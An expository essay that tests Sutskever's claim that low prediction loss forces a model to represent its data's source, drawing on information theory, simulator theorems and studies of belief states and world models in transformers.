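In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever answered that good prediction requires a model to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that to compress the statistics of human writing, a network has to work out what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* quotes him as saying that a network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

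Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this kind of intuition "natural, but not formal". Sutskever didn't set it out as a proof, but we can reconstruct one with four premises:

1. Only the true distribution of the data minimizes expected log loss.
2. Training brings a model close to that minimum.
3. A model that is close to the minimum on average gives nearly the right probabilities in each context.
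4. Computing those probabilities requires the states of the process that produced the data.

If all four were true, a model with low loss would have to represent its source.

### Different processes with the same output

A model reaches the minimum expected log loss only if its distribution matches the source's, because the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when two distributions agree. But different processes can produce the same distribution. Suppose one program prints fair coin flips as 0s and 1s, while another flips two fair coins each time and prints 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Every string has the same probability under both programs, so even a perfect predictor of the output doesn't reveal which one is running.

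A defender can reasonably reply that this difference does not affect the data, so "the process" should mean any process with the right output distribution. But this reply gives up the idea that prediction reveals how the data came about.

The theorem also assumes that the true distribution is among those the learner can choose, which is often false when the learner is limited to fast predictors. For example, a fast program can print a pseudorandom generator's output and then its seed, but no fast predictor can compute the probability of each next bit.

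### Records with a pseudorandom part

Suppose a company keeps an archive of records with 1,000 bits each. In every record, 800 bits are a form with 200 bits of entropy, and a fast model can learn all of the form's patterns. The other 200 bits come from a secure generator, which uses one secret 128-bit seed for the whole archive. The losses per record are:

| Predictor | Form | Generator output | Total |
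|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Best fast predictor | 200 | about 200 | about 400 |
| Unlimited predictor | 200 | almost 0 | about 200 |

The unlimited predictor incurs a one-time loss of 128 bits in identifying the seed. Averaged over a million records, that is about a ten-thousandth of a bit per record.

During training, the loss might fall from 1,000 bits to 400 and stay there. The model would then have saved 600 of the possible 800 bits, and its loss would be the same if the other 200 were coin flips. Those 200 bits, half of the remaining loss, would be apparent randomness.

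A model with this loss contains nothing usable about the seed. If a fast program can produce the forms, the earlier result about weights implies that no efficient test can distinguish the model's weights from weights trained on an archive with coin flips in place of the generator's output, and that archive has no seed. The model doesn't need the generator's code either, because the code wouldn't lower its loss without the seed. The low loss is therefore good evidence that the model has learned the form, but no evidence about the rest of the source.

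Training can't always approach the entropy. Gradient descent may not even reach the loss of the best fast predictor, as its failures on parity functions show. The best counterargument is that natural data may contain little that resembles a pseudorandom generator's output, and larger models have learned to predict many tokens that smaller ones couldn't. This makes further progress likely, but it doesn't establish how far the best feasible loss on text is above the entropy.

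### Small average errors

Suppose a model does come close to the minimum, with an average excess loss of $\delta$ bits per token. By Pinsker's inequality, its probability for any set of next tokens is then off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta \ln 2}{2}}$$

on average. For an excess of 0.01 bits, this is about 6 percentage points. But the same average allows the model to give only 50% to a token that the context makes certain, once in every hundred tokens. In a trillion tokens, that could happen ten billion times. The average also puts no limit on errors in contexts that never occur in the data.

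Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied this gap for data from a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and rules for which tokens may come next in each. They say a model recovers the automaton if it can generate exactly the sequences that the automaton allows. They prove that a model does this if and only if it is right about which tokens can come next after every valid sequence, so being nearly always right is not enough.

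Their example is a variant of Connect Four in which two players take turns dropping disks into seven columns of 1,000 rows until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and a move is invalid only if its column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board, yet in more than 99% of possible states it never produces an invalid move.

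The model's log loss is also close to the minimum. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the first column fills up only near the end of the game, and the model's excess loss is about 0.03 bits per move, or 1.2% of its total loss. As with predictors that see only a short window, the average loss can be low even when the model lacks a state that matters a great deal at a few moments.

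However, this model hasn't reached the minimum loss. Counting the disks would lower its loss by about 230 bits per game, so a defender can say that the model should learn to count with further training. Whether it does depends on how easily gradient descent finds the method and whether other improvements would lower the loss more.

### Simulators with the wrong probabilities

A fast model can be wrong in nearly every context and still pass every test in a large family. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, proved a general theorem about this in 2009. Let $g(x)$ be the true probability that the next bit is 1 in context $x$. The function $g$ may be as complicated as we like, even a table of random numbers. Fix a family of tests $f$ with values between 0 and 1, and a margin $\varepsilon$. Then there is a function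 $h$, which combines a limited number of these tests, such that for every test in the family

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)h(x)]\big| \le \varepsilon.$$

For instance, $f$ could pick out the contexts that contain a certain word. The condition then requires that the word appear together with a next bit of 1 about equally often in the real data and in data simulated with $h$.

One way to build $h$ is to start with $h = 1/2$ everywhere and correct it repeatedly. Whenever some test $f$ violates the condition, we add $\varepsilon f$ to $h$ or subtract it, whichever reduces the difference, then set any values below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. Each correction lowers the average squared error $\mathbb{E}[(g-h)^2]$ by at least $\varepsilon^2$. That error is at most 1/4 at the start and can't become negative, so there are at most $1/(4\varepsilon^2)$ corrections. For a margin of 0.05,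 the maximum is 100, however complicated $g$ is.

Trevisan and colleagues stress that $h$ need not agree with $g$ on many inputs. Suppose $g$ is a pseudorandom function with one output bit, so that the next bit is always determined. The constant $h = 1/2$ passes every fast test, although all of its probabilities are off by 50 percentage points. A better training method could not fix this, because when $g$ takes only the values 0 and 1, no function in the test family has an average error much below half that of $h$.

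Hu and Vadhan describe a stronger version that also covers tests that receive the simulator's predicted probabilities. In these theorems the simulator is larger than the tests it fools, so a larger test might distinguish it from the source. Trevisan and colleagues showed that, if the size of the tests is fixed in advance, a simulator can't in general be smaller than the tests.

Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, avoided this limit by letting the size depend on $g$. They show that for every $g$ with values 0 and 1, there is a size $s$ at which a simulator fools all tests of size up to $s^{100}$, with a margin of 0.1. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that this holds even when no function of polynomial size approximates $g$ well. The size $s$ is polynomial in the input length $n$, but the bound is $n^{10^{300}}$, so the theorem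 doesn't guarantee a simulator small enough to build.

### Inference that the source never performed

A model may also have to contain something its source lacks. Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever's remark that a model able to name the criminal in a murder mystery must have worked out the answer from the evidence. The mystery's author may have started with the answer, and so would not have needed to work it out.

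The experiments with hidden inputs reproduce this situation. Finzi and colleagues suggest a strategy that models might use to predict rule 30 when some starting cells are hidden, and it fits both the losses and the steep growth in computation. With five hidden cells, a predictor can run the rule on all 32 possible settings and drop those that disagree with the final row as each cell is revealed. Each cell on which the remaining settings split evenly adds one bit to the loss and removes half of them. After five such cells only one setting remains, and the rest of the row is predictable. The source only runs the rule on one starting row and hides some of that row's cells, so it contains no search.

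The estimated epiplexity, which measures the length of the best model, rose with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with the models having learned an additional method, although the researchers inferred the method from losses and the amount of compute used, not from the networks' circuits.

In the other experiment, the source printed a table of transition probabilities, with one row for each of eight symbols, but left out some of the rows. The models first learned to look up the visible rows and to use each symbol's overall frequency for the missing ones. Later they also learned to count transitions, which the source never does. When some but not all rows were missing, the final loss matched a combination of looking up and counting. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when all rows were visible or all were missing, because each of those extremes requires only one of the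 two methods.

The same difference is built into a variational autoencoder, a generative model with two networks. One network turns hidden causes into data, and the other infers the causes from the data. Training requires both networks, but generating new samples requires only the first.

Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer the best model can be than the program that generated its data, even if the model gets somewhat more computing time, but they haven't proved this.

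These results support part of Sutskever's claim, because prediction can force a network to infer hidden causes. But they are evidence against calling what the network learns a copy of the process.

### Belief states

The premise about states is most plausible when the process has a few hidden states that a predictor can easily track. One example in Shai and colleagues' paper repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random bit.

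A predictor that starts partway through the sequence has no information about its position in the cycle, so it gives each of the three steps (a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random bit) a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol it sees is a 1, that symbol is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit. The next symbol is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and the symbol after it must be 0.

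Such a list of probabilities for the hidden states is a belief state, which *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines as containing everything in the past that helps predict the future. Predicting only the next token sometimes doesn't require the belief state. After 01, the process always prints the random bit next. After 10, it is equally likely to print the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol is 0 half the time in both cases, but the symbols after that follow different patterns. A predictor that treated the two cases alike would lose nothing on this symbol, but it would have to tell them apart to predict later ones.

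Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes like this and looked for the belief states inside the networks. One process has three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal when drawn as points in a triangle. A linear formula recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the network's final layer. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It disappeared when they assigned the belief states to the wrong inputs, so the formula wasn't producing a fractal from arbitrary numbers.

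In another process, many of the 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. The networks still represented them differently, but this was visible only in the combined activations of all layers. The distances between the representations matched the distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and the distances between next-token probabilities much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$).

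Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open language models on 40 hidden-state processes that the models had not been trained on. Each model read 20,000 letters from a process, and its predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters before leveling off. After that, linear formulas recovered the belief states from the model's activations with an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer.

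They also changed the activations for the last ten letters to match a different belief state. The models' predictions moved to the probabilities implied by that belief, but inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is stronger evidence than the linear formulas alone because it shows that the models use the information the formulas extract.

However, Balcells and colleagues chose low-entropy processes that the models predicted well. In three of the four process families, the formulas also scored surprisingly high on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it, so part of the score comes from general features of the activations. On a typical process, the best-studied model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted about as accurately as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Whether the models use the information about later symbols remains unresolved.

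A transformer can also use its whole context at every step, so it doesn't have to carry a compact summary forward. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* therefore adds a second training goal, predicting the network's own next hidden state, to help it form belief states. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the study of belief states to interacting agents. It specifies the process in advance and computes the belief states exactly, unlike tests that try to infer an unknown world model from a network's behavior.

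### Board games, taxi rides and orbits

Board games are harder than these small processes but still have known states. Researchers have trained transformers on lists of Othello and chess moves and recovered the positions of the pieces from the activations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites evidence that the Othello network's moves depend on this information. It also cites an analysis that found the same network's representation of the game to be fragmented, and notes that formulas fitted to activations can make an unsound world model look sound.

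Vafa and colleagues looked at behavior instead. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Their activations also seemed to encode the taxi's location.

The researchers then compared longer continuations. Two routes should allow the same continuations exactly when they lead to the same intersection. The models often failed these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning also failed when the researchers forced detours. A model can therefore encode the current intersection and still misrepresent how the streets connect.

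In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in new solar systems. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet. If the model had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples. Instead, its predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed depending on the set of solar systems.

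But predicting these orbits didn't require a force law. The simulations leave out the planets' pull on each other, so every planet moves in an ellipse, and Kepler's geometric rules are enough to predict its path. Representing Newton's law as well would not have lowered the network's loss. The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits accurately without representing Newton's law, but not that it would fail to learn the law if the law improved its predictions.

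Vafa and colleagues found a similar result for Othello. After further training on small new data sets, the model tended to treat two positions as alike if they had the same legal next moves, even if the boards differed. The original training had rewarded legal moves. Models that extrapolated more in line with the true states also did better on new tasks that depended on those states.

### Structure that lowers the loss

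A weaker version of Sutskever's claim holds in all of these examples. Suppose a model with running time $T$ has an expected loss of at most $L_T + \delta$, where $L_T$ is again the lowest that any predictor can reach in that time. Then no change that keeps the running time within $T$ can lower the model's loss by more than $\delta$. The model must therefore already use every regularity that would otherwise have allowed a larger reduction within that time.

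In the archive, a model within 1 bit of the 400-bit minimum must use any pattern in the form that would lower the loss by more than 1 bit per record, but it doesn't have to compute the generator. If each record began with a fresh 128-bit seed for its own generator output, the best loss would be 328 bits per record, 200 for the form and 128 for the seed. A model that couldn't compute the generator would have a loss of about 528 bits, so a loss near 328 would show that the model computes the generator's output from its seed. Computing the generator lowers the loss only in this second archive, although the generator is equally simple in both.

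The same reasoning explains the other cases. In the Connect Four variant, a model has to take account of full columns only if its loss is within 0.03 bits per move of the minimum. In the orbit data, any method that yields the right ellipses is enough for low loss.

This conclusion is about what a model's predictions take into account, not how the model computes them. It holds equally for a transformer that predicts a linear congruential generator by copying digits from earlier numbers and for one that solves for the formula.

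A theorem that Dwork and Tankala report makes the conclusion more exact for neural networks. Minimizing squared loss over all networks of a given size produces a simulator of the stronger kind, whose tests also take the predictions as input, except at a limited number of sizes. If the best network of some size fails such a test, a somewhat larger network can correct the failure and lower the loss noticeably. For predictions of a single bit, the loss is at most 1/4 to begin with, so if every correction lowers it by at least 0.001, there can be at most 250 corrections. The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which gradient descent may not do.

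To apply this to a language model, we would need to know $L_T$ for text. The lowest measured loss is only an upper bound on it, so we can't tell how small $\delta$ is or which regularities a model must already exploit. The structure that lowers the loss can also change with the budget, as seems to have happened for the networks trained on rule 54.
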